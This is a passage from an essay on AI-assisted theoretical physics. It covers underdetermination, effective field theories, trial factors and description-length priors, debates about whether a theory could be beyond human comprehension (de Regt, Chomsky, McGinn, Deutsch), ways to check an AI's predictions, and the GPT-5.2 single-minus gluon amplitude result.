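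Unification is a better reason to prefer one theory among several that fit the data. Laudan and Jarrett Leplin pointed out that a theory can gain support from evidence it doesn't itself predict. Kepler's ellipses follow from Newton's law of gravity, which also explains the tides, so the tides are indirect evidence for ellipses. Another curve that fitted the planets equally well would not have this support. But someone has to find the more general theory first, and other general theories may explain the same evidence equally well.

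New data is the most reliable way to choose among theories that fit the existing data. Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025), in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, trained networks to predict the motion of simulated systems, starting with a weight on a spring. Each network could build its law of motion from 172 possible terms. The spring needs only one, but one network used 42. The researchers then added a pendulum, a planet's orbit and harder systems, and required a single law to cover them all. Some networks that had predicted the spring well now failed, so the added systems ruled out laws that the spring could not. One network that still succeeded went from using 20 terms for the spring to 6, and the successful networks' laws came to resemble a standard formulation of mechanics. Part of that agreement came from the set-up, because the 172 terms included the ingredients of this formulation and the data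 came in the coordinates that suit it.

### Particles too heavy to notice

Particle physicists can produce the rivals that Kitcher asked for, in unlimited numbers. The standard illustration is Enrico Fermi's 1934 theory of the weak force. A muon decays into an electron and two neutrinos. In the Standard Model a W boson carries the force between them, and contributes a factor

g² / (M_W² − q²)

to the amplitude, the number whose square gives the probability. Here g is the strength of the weak force, M_W is the mass of the W, and q measures the energy and momentum that the W carries. In this decay q can't exceed the muon's mass of 0.106 GeV, so q² is less than two millionths of M_W². Without it, only the ratio g²/M_W² is left. Fermi's theory has no W at all. Four particles simply meet at a point, and *Field Theory and Standard Model* gives the strength of their interaction as

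G_F = g² / (4√2·M_W²)

The muon's lifetime fixes G_F, and therefore the ratio of M_W to g, which is about 123 GeV, but it doesn't fix M_W or g separately. A W of 80.4 GeV with g = 0.65 fits, and so does a W of 160.8 GeV with g = 1.31. These two theories differ by about one part in a million in muon decay, but by about 25% in the amplitude of a process with q = 40 GeV, so measuring such a process could distinguish them. An extra assumption also helps, as *Top quark physics in the Large Hadron Collider era* (2017) explains. For example, a physicist who assumes that g is less than 1 can conclude that the W is lighter than 123 GeV.

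Fermi's theory is an effective field theory, which means it leaves out the heavy particles and replaces their influence with extra interactions between the light ones. Kumar and colleagues search over terms of this kind. The general result behind effective field theories is the decoupling theorem, which *The Physics of the Chiral Fermions* attributes in its full form to Appelquist and Carazzone. Under this theorem, at energies far below a particle's mass M, the particle's effects either shrink as M grows or look exactly like a change in the parameters of the theory without it. Physicists have to measure those parameters anyway, so they can't detect the second kind of effect.

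Suppose a new particle of mass M shifts measurements near the W mass by a fraction (80 GeV/M)², which is more than many theories predict. The current error on the W mass is about one part in 10,000, so the shift is smaller than the error once M is above roughly 8,000 GeV. Infinitely many theories have particles heavier than that, and Wells calls the result the "infinite underdetermination problem". Agrawal and colleagues count sixteen powers of ten between the energy scale of the weak force and the Planck scale, where quantum effects of gravity should become strong, and new particles could be anywhere in between.

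Albert's top quark did not have this problem because its effect on the W mass grows with its own mass. The theorem assumes that couplings stay fixed as M rises, but the top gets its mass from its coupling to the Higgs field, so a heavier top also has a stronger coupling. The top was therefore unusually well suited to a search through indirect effects.

One sensible reaction is to believe the effective theory and stay neutral about everything heavier. This makes almost no difference to predictions for the LHC, but it is less satisfactory for anyone who wants the underlying theory. It also doesn't remove every choice. *The Spectre of Underdetermination in Modern Cosmology* (2025) notes that the physicist still has to decide which fields and symmetries the effective theory contains. Some rival theories also involve no heavy particles. *Permanent Underdetermination from Approximate Empirical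 Equivalence in Field Theory* (2016) compares theories of massless particles with theories that give the same particles a very small mass. In some cases, no experiment could tell them apart if the mass were small enough.

### How many tests it would take

Alexander and colleagues calculated their figure of 10⁵⁰ candidates by multiplying together the number of tokens that the grammar permits at each step. If exactly one candidate is true and all are equally likely at the start, finding the true one takes log₂(10⁵⁰), or about 166, bits of evidence. This is equivalent to the answers to about 166 yes-or-no questions that each eliminate half of the remaining candidates.

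An experimental test can do better than halve the field. If each wrong theory has a 5% chance of passing a test, and the tests are independent, then the expected number of wrong theories left after n tests is

10⁵⁰ × 0.05ⁿ

The expected number of surviving wrong theories is 3.6 after 38 tests and 0.18 after 39, so it takes 39 tests to bring the number below one. If the 17 degrees of freedom in the electroweak fit by Fischer and colleagues counted as 17 such tests, nearly 10²⁸ wrong theories would survive.

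The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the assumptions | Tests needed |
| --- | --- |
| None | 39 |
| Each theory appears 3.6 million times, because its ten sets of matter fields can come in any order | 34 |
| Every theory has ten parameters that an optimiser can tune to match ten measurements | Up to 49 |
| The tests are correlated: a theory that has passed one has a 50% chance of passing each later one | 163 |
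| Some wrong theories differ from the true one only in particles too heavy to notice | No number is enough |

The third row includes "up to" because the 10⁵⁰ theories already include some that differ only in parameter values. Correlations like those in the fourth row are common. For example, several electroweak measurements depend on the same loop corrections, so a theory that gets one of them right will tend to get the others right. Consistency conditions, by contrast, can remove a great many candidates before any experiment.

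The calculation also assumes that the true theory always passes. If random errors gave it only a 95% chance of passing each test, it would pass all 39 just 14% of the time. This is one reason physicists use a total chi-squared rather than reject a theory for a single bad result.

How much a test excludes depends on how widely the candidates' predictions are spread. If their predictions for the W mass were spread evenly between 80 and 81 GeV, 17% would fall within two sigma of the 2002 LEP value. With today's much smaller error, 3% would pass the same test. Halving the error only halves the fraction that passes, a gain of one bit, so a new kind of measurement is usually more useful than a more precise version of an old one. Because of decoupling, many candidates' predictions cluster around the Standard Model's value, and a measurement that agrees with the Standard Model excludes hardly any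 of those candidates.

### Priors and description length

Bayes's rule applies to two rival theories as it does to an excess that may or may not be real. Physicists give each theory a probability before they see the data, called its prior. If both theories then fit the data equally well, the odds between them do not change. Bayes's rule therefore cannot break a tie, but it does force physicists to write down the preference that breaks it. That preference can greatly change how much evidence a theory needs. If physicists had given the true theory a prior of one in a million instead of one in 10⁵⁰, five of the tests above would have been enough to make it more likely than not, which is 34 fewer.

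Description length is one way to choose a prior. The researcher adds the number of bits needed to write down the theory to the number needed to write down the data with the theory's help, and picks the theory with the smallest total. A theory that fits well saves bits on the data because the researcher only has to record its errors. With normally distributed errors, the data part is χ²/(2 ln 2) plus a constant, so an extra particle that takes k bits to describe is worth including only if it lowers χ² by more than about 1.39k. This is the same as using Bayes's rule with a prior that halves for every extra bit.

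The result depends on the language used to write the theory. Suppose a new particle takes ten tokens in Albert's vocabulary of 211. If every token is equally likely, each takes 7.7 bits, and the particle has to lower chi-squared by 107 to justify the added length. But most tokens are illegal at any given point, and Albert's perplexity of 1.75 corresponds to an average of only 0.8 bits per token. At that rate, the same particle has to lower chi-squared by just 11 on the same data. Having words for useful ideas also makes some theories shorter. Albert can refer to the Higgs field's value in empty space with a single token, which might take a page in another language.

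A theory's description length depends on the language it is written in, but only to a limited extent. A program that translates one general-purpose language into another has a fixed length, and switching languages can't change any theory's length by more than that. With enough data, the difference stops mattering. But a translation program can easily take thousands of bits, while the entire search through Albert's theory space involves 166 bits.

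### Correcting for having looked in many places

A local significance is calculated for one place in the search, so it overstates the evidence when chance could also have produced an excess elsewhere. Physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect. Gross and Vitells (2010), in *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics*, measure it with a trial factor, which is the probability that chance produces an equally significant excess anywhere in the search divided by the probability that it does so at one chosen place.

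The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, multiplies the probability by the number of places searched. It is always safe, but too strict when the places overlap. Gross and Vitells' method estimates how many effectively independent places there are, N, from a modest number of simulations without a signal. For an excess of Z sigma, the trial factor is then about

1 + 1.25·N·Z

In their example, N is 5.58, so a 5 sigma excess has a trial factor of 36 and a global significance of about 4.3 sigma. For the Higgs boson, ATLAS had a trial factor of about 100, which reduced the significance from 5.9 sigma to 5.1 sigma.

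The size of the look-elsewhere effect depends on the width of the signal and on what counts as "elsewhere". A search for narrow peaks has more independent places to look than a search for broad ones in the same histogram. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026) point out in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* that a graduate student might count one histogram, while the director of a laboratory might count every analysis done there. In 1968 the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld counted the whole field. He estimated that it produced at least 100,000 potential bumps a year, enough for several 4 sigma fluctuations, and advised theorists to wait for nearly 5 sigma.

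Bayes's rule gives a similar penalty. If a peak's position is uncertain by σ and the search covers a range R, the evidence for a signal at a fixed strength is roughly exp(Z²/2) divided by R/(2.5σ). With Z = 4 and σ = 10 GeV, a range of 1,000 GeV gives evidence of about 75 to 1, while a range of 10,000 GeV gives 7.5 to 1 for the same peak. Grosso and colleagues explain that both approaches penalize a search for the number of signals that can be distinguished using the data.

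### Does a bigger search produce more false fits?

Trying billions of theories makes a machine more likely to mistake noise for a real effect only if the theories make many different predictions. If a million theories each predict one narrow peak, and a histogram has room for 40 distinguishable peaks, they make only about 40 different predictions. Adding another million such theories doesn't make it any more likely that one will match a random bump. Allowing theories with two peaks adds 780 predictions, and allowing three adds another 9,880. The risk of fitting noise grows with the range of shapes a search can fit, and a flexible network can fit almost any shape.

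Reusing the data makes this problem worse. Grosso and colleagues describe a result by the statistician David Freedman, who fitted a quantity using many variables unrelated to it. When he kept only the variables that looked promising and fitted again, they reliably looked significant. A search that keeps its best theories and tunes them on the same measurements can likewise make them look better supported than they are.

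The look-elsewhere correction doesn't address a second kind of error: an excess can be real and the theory proposed to explain it still wrong. The number of candidate theories matters for this error, even if they all predict the same peak, because they all fit the data and at most one is true. If the 750 GeV excess had come from a real particle, physicists would still have had to work out which of the proposed explanations, if any, was right.

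Physicists can search as widely as they like without increasing the first kind of error if they take one of three precautions.

Researchers can run the entire search many times on simulated data with no new physics and count how often it finds a result at least as good as the one from the real data. Grosso and colleagues regard this as the gold standard, but confirming a 5 sigma result takes about ten million runs. At a little under an hour each, those runs would take about 1,000 years on Albert's single GPU. Checking a 3 sigma result would take a few months to a year.

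Physicists can also fix a weight for every theory before seeing the data, with the weights adding up to no more than one. They multiply each theory's likelihood ratio against the Standard Model by its weight and add the results, averaging over any free parameters instead of tuning them. If the Standard Model is right, the expected total is at most 1, so the chance that it reaches 20 is at most 5%. This holds for any number of theories, even infinitely many, however much their predictions overlap. Description length can supply the weights, since a theory of k bits can have a weight of 2⁻ᵏ. Unusual theories then need strong evidence. For example, a theory of 30 bits would have to lower chi-squared by about 48 to reach 20 on its own. The method fails if someone chooses the language for describing theories after seeing an excess in the data. This is a problem for systems like the FERMIACC, because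 a general language model may have been trained on text about the excess, and its ranking of theories would then already depend on the data.

The remaining option is a held-out test, where only the theories that physicists check against the new data count as tries.

A wide search can also turn up rival theories that people haven't thought of. *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) argues that physicists have to construct alternatives to a theory, at least in part, before they can judge how well it is doing. *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017) sets out the "no alternatives argument", in which a long and unsuccessful search for rivals counts in a theory's favour. A machine could make that search far more thorough, but only within its own theory space. If Albert found no rival to a theory, that result would not rule out rivals that its grammar can't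 express. In practice, Albert found six theories that contain a top quark, and the next step would be to find a measurement for which those six predict different results.

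## What it means for a theory to be beyond human comprehension

Albert and the FERMIACC have proposed only ordinary quantum field theories, which a trained physicist can read. In the most ambitious version of the proposal, a machine would write a correct theory that no human can follow. This could happen in at least four ways, and people often discuss it without specifying which one they mean.

| Obstacle | What stops people | What could help |
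| --- | --- | --- |
| Too long | Each step is easy, but there are too many for one person to survey | Sharing the work, better notation or a shorter argument |
| Too slow | Getting an answer takes more steps than people could carry out in a lifetime, even together | New mathematics that skips most of the steps |
| Unlearned concepts | The theory uses ideas that nobody has learned yet | Time and teaching |
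| Out of reach | No human mind could ever form the ideas | Nothing, unless people can change what their brains are able to do |

A group can read an argument that is too long for one person. Someone who reads 50 pages a day for 50 years gets through about 900,000 pages, so an argument of ten million pages would take eleven such lifetimes. A thousand people reading at the same rate could divide it up and finish in 200 days, though none of them would have read all of it. Better notation can also make a theory shorter. James Clerk Maxwell needed twenty equations for his theory of electromagnetism in the 1860s, and physicists now write it in four.

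Physics normally involves concepts that physicists haven't learned yet. The Harvard physicist Lisa Randall told Overbye that she could readily imagine computers finding equations nobody knows how to interpret. She said this isn't very different from having measurements nobody can explain yet.

A theory that humans have not yet understood is hard to distinguish from one they cannot understand. If physicists study a machine's theory for ten years without understanding it, they might succeed in the eleventh year or never. Only someone understanding the theory would settle the question, because failure, however long it lasts, is consistent with both possibilities.

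### The four-colour theorem

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer. In outline, the proof goes like this:

1. Suppose that some maps need five colours, and take the smallest of them.
2. It must contain at least one arrangement of regions from a list of more than 1,000.
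3. Every arrangement on the list is "reducible", which means that if a map containing it needs five colours, so does some smaller map.
4. This contradicts the choice of the smallest map, so no map needs five colours.

A student can follow this outline, but the third step required a computer to check every arrangement. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, describes the dispute that followed. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko called a proof surveyable if mathematicians can definitively check it by hand, and argued that this proof wasn't. Paul Teller replied that Appel and Haken did survey all the arrangements, using a computer.

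They were arguing about whether a computer's check can replace a person's. Neither thought the proof contained an idea too hard for mathematicians, so it is a clear case of a proof whose only difficulty is its length.

### The mass of the proton

The theory of the strong force has a Lagrangian that fits on one line, but nobody can work out the proton's mass from it by hand. Physicists replace space and time with a grid of points and have a computer generate many random arrangements of the gluon field, with the probabilities the theory gives. For each arrangement, the computer calculates how strong a signal from three quarks still is after different lengths of time, then averages the results over all the arrangements. The rate at which this average eventually fades gives the mass, and the best results agree with the measured 938 MeV to within a few percent.

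Suppose a calculation takes a year on a machine that does a trillion operations a second, a modest speed for a supercomputer. That is about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations. One person doing one operation a second without sleep would need about a trillion years, and all eight billion people on Earth sharing the work would need about 125 years.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced the standard term for this situation, "epistemic opacity." In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008), he defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know all of its epistemically relevant elements, which are roughly the steps that matter for justifying the result. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

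The definition applies to processes, such as calculations, so people can understand a theory without being able to follow the calculation that gets a number from it. Humphreys also thinks that the opacity would disappear if mathematicians found an exact solution. To take a simple case, adding up the whole numbers from 1 to a million takes 999,999 additions, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the total, 500,000,500,000, without them. Calling a calculation "essentially opaque" therefore doesn't rule out a better way to get the same answer.

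Beisbart objects that Humphreys never explains which elements are relevant. If they are large chunks of the calculation, such as the state of the simulated system at each moment, there may be few enough for a scientist to inspect, in which case the process isn't opaque. If they are single additions, there are far too many to know, but it isn't obvious that anyone needs to know them. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek avoid the problem by asking whether people can check the whole justification by hand. Beisbart instead calls a method more opaque the harder it is for people to know and understand why its results arise. San Pedro's *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* also argues that opacity comes in degrees.

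Physicists' understanding of the proton mass calculation is better described as a matter of degree than with a yes or no. They can't check the arithmetic, but they can test the calculation by changing the grid spacing, comparing independent programs and calculating the masses of other particles. More importantly, they know a good deal about why the answer is near 938 MeV.

### Seeing consequences without calculating

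The Dutch philosopher Henk de Regt built an account of understanding on this kind of knowledge, partly with the physicist and philosopher Dennis Dieks. According to a review of his book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, de Regt counts a theory as intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its qualitatively characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. On his account, scientists understand a phenomenon when they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and doesn't contradict itself.

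The proton passes easily. The strong force keeps its three main quarks within a radius of about 0.84 femtometres (a femtometre is 10⁻¹⁵ metres). In quantum mechanics, squeezing a light particle into a space of radius r gives it an energy of roughly

ħc / r ≈ 197 MeV·fm / 0.84 fm ≈ 235 MeV

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and c is the speed of light. Three quarks therefore have about 700 MeV, three quarters of the proton's mass. The quarks' own masses add up to only about 9 MeV. A physicist can see from this that nearly all of the proton's mass is energy of confinement, and that it would be heavy even if its quarks weighed nothing. The estimate takes the radius from experiment, so it can't replace the supercomputer, but it does explain why the supercomputer's answer is reasonable.

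The language model in the FERMIACC missed a consequence of this kind when it gave the new particle S a weak coupling to gluons.

De Regt's test depends on the scientists' skills as well as the theory. A theory that baffles today's physicists may be intelligible to their students, so it makes little sense to call a theory unintelligible without saying to whom. The test is also only a sufficient condition, so a theory that fails it might be intelligible in some other way.

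The review also raises the opposite problem, that a made-up story could be intelligible, consistent and compatible with the evidence without giving real understanding. The 500 explanations of the 750 GeV excess are good examples. Each was intelligible, and some fitted the data for a few months, but the excess turned out to be a statistical fluctuation.

### Quantum mechanics and Newton's gravity

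Quantum mechanics also passes de Regt's test. The lowest energy of an electron in a box of width L is proportional to 1/L², so halving the width quadruples the energy. Physicists can therefore correctly predict, without solving any equations, that very small crystals will glow bluer as they shrink.

Physicists disagree about what quantum mechanics tells them about the world. When an experiment has two possible outcomes, the theory gives a probability for each. Some physicists think that only one outcome happens, while others think that both do, in separate branches of reality. The theory isn't too long to follow, and undergraduates learn its concepts every year. If it is incomprehensible, it is because comprehension requires a picture of what is really happening, and physicists haven't agreed on one.

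The linguist Noam Chomsky argues in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (2014) that physicists gave up on such a picture long ago. In his account, Galileo and his successors counted a theory as intelligible only if a craftsman could in principle build a machine that worked the same way, with parts that push on each other. Newton's gravity failed this test because it acts across empty space. Newton himself called such action at a distance "so great an Absurdity" that no competent thinker could believe it. Physicists kept the theory anyway, and over time they lowered their goal from making sense of the world to making sense of their theories about it.

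De Regt's test uses the lower standard. By the older one, physicists have been using an incomprehensible theory with great success for more than 300 years, so an opaque theory from a machine would be less of a break with the past than it seems. But there is a big difference, because Newton's critics could follow every calculation in his book even though they couldn't accept the force.

### What machines could add to understanding

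In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) use de Regt and Dieks's account of scientific understanding to ask how machines could help scientists achieve it. They collected reports from dozens of scientists and describe three roles machines could play.

A machine can play two roles in science that leave the understanding to people. It can be a computational microscope that simulates things no experiment can show. For example, simulations of the virus behind COVID-19 revealed that the sugars on its spike protein do more than biologists had thought. It can also be a source of inspiration. A computer search for the structure of ammonia under high pressure found alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄ where researchers had expected densely packed NH₃. The researchers recognised a process familiar from acid chemistry, in which molecules pass a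 proton to one another, and chemists can now apply the idea to ammonia without running a simulation.

The remaining role is an agent of understanding, a machine that understands for itself. Krenn and colleagues found no examples in 2022. They didn't count AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because it doesn't provide principles that people can use elsewhere.

To recognise such an agent, they propose a test with a teacher, a student and a referee. The teacher, which may be a machine, explains a theory to a human student. The referee then questions both separately. If the referee finds no difference in quality between their explanations, the teacher has understanding.

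This is a sensible test for theories that people can learn, but a machine might perfectly understand a theory that people can't learn and still fail, because it couldn't teach the theory to any student. Krenn and colleagues present successful teaching as a sufficient condition for understanding, so a failure shouldn't count against the machine. But a few lines later they write that a machine that truly understands something will be able to explain it, which makes teaching a necessary condition as well. They believe, without giving an argument, that this should always be possible, even for ideas far beyond what experts know today. Several people have argued against that belief.

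### The case for limits

Matthew Schwartz argued at a physics meeting in Denver in March 2026 that humans may be unable to understand a theory of everything, just as cats will never understand chess. He reasoned that humans are only the smartest things to have evolved on Earth so far (Chua, 2026, *Is ‘vibe physics’ the future?*). He also argued that machines can hold more in memory, handle longer equations and visualise spaces with more dimensions, and that language models grow about tenfold each year, by number of parameters, while people don't.

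Most of this supports a weaker conclusion than Schwartz drew. More memory and the ability to handle longer equations help when a theory is too long or too slow to work through, and people already use computers for both problems. The claim that a theory could be out of reach therefore depends entirely on the comparison with cats. That comparison isn't very close, because physicists can write down the rules of any stated theory, ask what its parts do and take lessons in it, while a cat can't do any of this for chess.

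Chomsky gives a better argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Humans are animals, and their genes determine what they can develop into.
2. The genes that make one kind of development possible rule out others. An embryo that grows arms can't also grow wings.
3. Minds develop in the same way. Rats never learn to run a maze that depends on prime numbers, however long they train, because they lack the concept.
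4. So there are probably problems that human minds can't solve, though a differently built mind might find them easy.

Human minds almost certainly have some limits, and Chomsky calls this a truism. But that is no reason to think that the laws of particle physics are beyond human understanding. Chomsky also admits that people can sometimes use instruments to match what ants and bees do by instinct. If the same is true of concepts, people with paper, computers and teachers may be able to understand ideas that an unaided brain could not.

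The philosopher Colin McGinn defined the limit more precisely in his 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?*. He calls a type of mind cognitively closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can't extend to an understanding of that theory. He points out that nothing about reality guarantees that humans can understand all of it. Monkeys can grasp some things that rats can't, but they can't grasp electrons. McGinn accepts that this shows only that closure is possible. He calls the long failure to explain consciousness "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive" evidence that human minds are closed to the explanation.

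He therefore gives a specific argument about consciousness. People can form concepts only of the kinds of experience they have, so they can't conceive what a bat experiences when it finds its way by echoes. A complete theory of how a bat's brain produces those experiences would have to use concepts that people can't form, so people could not fully understand it.

Even if this argument holds for bats, it doesn't carry over to particle physics, which doesn't require understanding any subjective experience. McGinn suggests in a footnote that the more arcane parts of quantum theory and cosmology may lie just within human limits. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, challenge his reasoning more generally. They argue that failing to find a theory intuitive doesn't imply being unable to represent it at all. People can write down, use and teach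 quantum mechanics, for example, without finding it intuitive.

McGinn and Chomsky even disagree about their main historical example. In the seventeenth century, John Locke thought the true science of matter would always be beyond human minds. McGinn thinks Locke now looks wrong, because physicists went on to develop that science. Chomsky thinks Locke was right, and that physicists succeeded only by lowering their standard for understanding. They agree on what physicists have achieved, so the dispute is about what "understand" means.

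### Deutsch's argument against limits

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, believes that humans can in principle understand anything that anyone can explain. He described his two-part argument for this to Carroll in *David Deutsch on Science, Complexity, and Explanation*.

The first is about computation. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that one simple machine can run any program that any other machine of its type can run. He conjectured that no computer of any kind could compute more. A human with pencil and paper can follow the same instructions, so people can carry out any computation that an AI can. They may need more memory or more than one lifetime, but they can write things down, build computers and pass the work on to the next generation.

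The second part is about explanation. Deutsch thinks that a mind either can create explanations or cannot, with nothing in between, and that humans can. He argues from the principle that people can achieve anything the laws of physics allow, given enough knowledge. If the laws allowed something that people could never do, whatever program their brains ran, scientists could test for that failure as they test for any other regularity. The failure would then be a law of physics, so the laws would not allow the thing after all.

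The first part is sound, but following instructions isn't the same as understanding them. A commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a discussion on LessWrong, gives the example of a small child who learns to manipulate the symbols of logic. The child can carry out every operation but doesn't know why anyone would want to, and couldn't work out the rules again after forgetting them. Another objection in the discussion is that people have finite memories, so a concept that needs more than a brain can hold at once may be out of reach, even if the person can look up every part of it.

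The second part has a more serious gap. No rat will ever run a prime-number maze, but this is a fact about rats' brains that is compatible with the known laws of physics, not a law itself. A permanent human failure to grasp some theory could be the same kind of fact. Deutsch could answer that humans, unlike rats, can create any explanation, but that is what the argument was supposed to establish. He also concedes that this ability has no rigorous definition and thinks it can't have one, because people can always invent new kinds of explanation.

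Chomsky himself replies that an infinite set of explanations need not include every explanation, just as the infinitely many sentences of English include none in Greek. This is a fair point about infinity, but English speakers can learn Greek, so the example doesn't show that people could never reach the missing explanations.

Deutsch has also responded to Martin Rees, who compared people trying to understand some aspects of reality to a chimpanzee trying to understand quantum theory. According to Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, Deutsch thinks accepting such limits is like going back to a belief in the supernatural. The article sides with Rees, arguing that natural selection shaped humans to reproduce, not to understand black holes. But humans worked out quantum theory even though selection didn't shape them to understand that either,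 so the evolutionary argument doesn't show where the limit is.

Neither side has shown whether a correct theory of particle physics could be beyond human comprehension. Even if Deutsch is right, his argument allows unlimited time and memory, which no physicist has. Humphreys warns philosophers against relying on what is possible only in principle. For the proposal, practical limits matter much sooner than limits in principle. Nobody alive could understand a theory that takes 10,000 years to learn, even if a human mind could grasp it given enough time.

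### Does physics need understanding?

De Regt argues that science needs intelligible theories, because it aims at correct explanations and scientists can construct those only from theories they find intelligible. A review of his book suggests an objection. If explanations are valuable only because they help scientists make correct predictions, then scientists could do without them if they had another source of correct predictions. Software also weakens the premise that scientists need intelligible theories to construct explanations, since FeynRules and MadGraph already turn a Lagrangian into predictions without anyone using physical judgement at each step.

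Several particle physicists interviewed by Malone for *AI's black box problem* (Physics World, 2026) took a practical view. David Sutherland of the University of Glasgow worries less about interpreting everything inside a model than about whether researchers can trust and reproduce its output. Admir Greljo of the University of Basel sees no fundamental reason why machines couldn't one day do all of the research. Humans could check the result by repeating the calculations and testing the predictions.

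Physicists already rely on some tools they don't fully understand. Machine learning helped pick out the rare collisions that contained Higgs bosons, and Malone reports that without it the same sensitivity would have required between 15% and 125% more data. Physicists could trust those programs because they could test them on simulated collisions where they knew the right answer, but they have no such answers against which to test a new theory of nature.

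Reproducibility can also mean several things. Running the same program again on the same data shows only that the program is consistent. If the FERMIACC misreads a selection cut, it can misread it the same way every time. A second group can check the result much better by writing its own program from the equations, but only if the theory is written clearly enough for outsiders to implement. New measurements are better still, because they can reveal a mistake that both groups made.

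More than 20 physicists discussed the same question in Santa Barbara in December 2025. *AI and the Research–Education Environment of Physics* (Thais, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the discussion. It ranks predictions that physicists make before the experiment as the most valuable, but also describes the aim of physics as reducing many phenomena to laws that are "comprehensible to humans". The participants accepted black boxes where the goal is an efficient numerical answer, as in the grid calculation of the proton's mass, and thought the need for interpretability varies between fields. They also raised the possibility of treating human-understood physics and AI-driven physics as separate kinds of science, perhaps with separate journals.

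Sutherland and Greljo seem to be right about testing a theory, because an experiment comes out the same way whether or not anyone understands the prediction. Understanding matters more when physicists want to make new predictions, as when they apply Newton's law to a spacecraft instead of a planet. A machine might be able to do this instead, in which case physics would still need understanding, but not necessarily by humans.

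Greljo's proposal also assumes that people know which calculations to repeat. If the theory had no Lagrangian, the machine would also have to supply the method of calculation, and people would need a reason to trust both the theory and the method.

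## Drawing predictions from a theory that nobody follows

Whether people can check a machine's theory by repeating its calculations, as Greljo expects, depends on the form the theory comes in.

| Form of the theory | Who can work out what it predicts | What physicists have to trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A known framework, such as a Lagrangian | Anyone with the standard programs | The programs, the file that describes the theory, and the usual approximations |
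| A new framework that comes with a procedure | Anyone who runs the procedure | That the procedure has no mistakes and covers the case in question |
| A form that only the proposing model can use | That model | The model's own report of what its theory predicts |

Drawing predictions is easiest when the theory belongs to a known framework, because physicists have tested the programs in the simulation chain for years on collisions they understand. Most mistakes would come from what the machine feeds into those programs, such as the FERMIACC's simplified theories and its coupling of 10. A physicist can catch both problems without knowing how the machine arrived at its theory.

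### Testing a procedure without understanding it

Suppose a model proposes a theory in unfamiliar mathematics and supplies a program that calculates the theory's predictions. A physicist enters the energies of two colliding particles, and the program returns the probability of each outcome, but nobody can follow why it works.

An experiment would test the program, so if its predictions keep coming true, it is useful to physicists even if it was wrongly derived from the theory's principles. An ordinary bug is a bigger worry, because it could make a true theory fail the test.

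Several checks can find bugs without anyone grasping the whole:

- **Known limits.** A new theory has to agree with the old one wherever experiments have confirmed the old one. Einstein's kinetic energy exceeds Newton's ½mv² by a fraction of about ¾v²/c². That is 0.75% at a tenth of the speed of light, and less than one part in a trillion for an airliner.
- **General conditions.** Krys, in *On theoretical physics, AI and human creativity*, mentions two that theories of particle collisions have to meet: momentum is conserved, and the probabilities of all the outcomes add up to 1. A program that gives 0.62, 0.31 and 0.09 is wrong, whatever the theory.
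- **Symmetries.** Rotating the whole experiment shouldn't change the answer, and neither should listing the same particles in a different order. The Uppsala network sometimes failed the second of these.
- **Special cases.** People can sometimes solve one simple version of a problem exactly and compare.
- **Independent implementations.** A second group's program, written without seeing the first, should give the same answers.

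Random testing makes these checks stronger, but only against common errors. Running 44 random tests gives a 99% chance of catching an error that affects 10% of inputs, but will almost certainly miss one that affects one input in a million.

The checks also mostly cover cases where people already know the answer, but a new theory is interesting for what it predicts in other cases. A theory can pass every comparison with older theories and still contain a term that disappears in every known limit, like the extra term in the formula for the Ω⁻.

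### The gluon formula

The best worked example so far is a formula for gluon amplitudes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro guessed in early 2026. *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula, a proof and a list of checks.

The formula describes processes in which one gluon has negative helicity and all the others have positive helicity. (Helicity is the direction of a particle's spin relative to its motion.) Physicists had generally taken the amplitude for this to be zero when there are more than three gluons and no loops, for the following reason:

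1. Each of the n gluons has a polarization vector. The amplitude pairs these vectors with each other or with the gluons' momenta.
2. A physicist can choose a reference direction that makes all the polarization vectors perpendicular, so pairing two of them gives zero.
3. Every polarization vector therefore has to pair with a momentum, but the diagrams supply at most n − 2 momenta.
4. At least one pairing is always zero, so the amplitude is zero.

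The argument fails when the gluons line up in a particular way, which the physicists call half-collinear, because the choice in step 2 then means dividing by zero. Real gluons can't line up like this, because it requires complex-valued momenta or a spacetime with two dimensions of time.

People, not GPT-5.2, found this loophole. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) traces the idea to papers published years earlier by Edward Witten and by Roiban, Spradlin and Volovich. The physicists then worked out the amplitudes by hand for three, four, five and six gluons and got expressions with 1, 2, 8 and 32 terms, which they couldn't simplify. Andrew Strominger, one of the physicists, said in Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) that an earlier version of ChatGPT "just fumbled" when they tried it in spring 2025.

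According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), GPT-5.2 Pro simplified the expressions for the case where the negative-helicity gluon decays into all the others. It then found a pattern in them and conjectured a formula for any number of gluons.

The four-gluon case is short enough to follow. Suppose gluon 1 decays into gluons 2, 3 and 4, which have equal frequencies. Each has a number z that describes its direction, and z̄ is the average of the three. Define four signs, each +1 or −1:

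- a is the sign of z₂ − z̄
- b is the sign of z₂ − z₃
- c is the sign of z₃ − z₄
- d is the sign of z̄ − z₄

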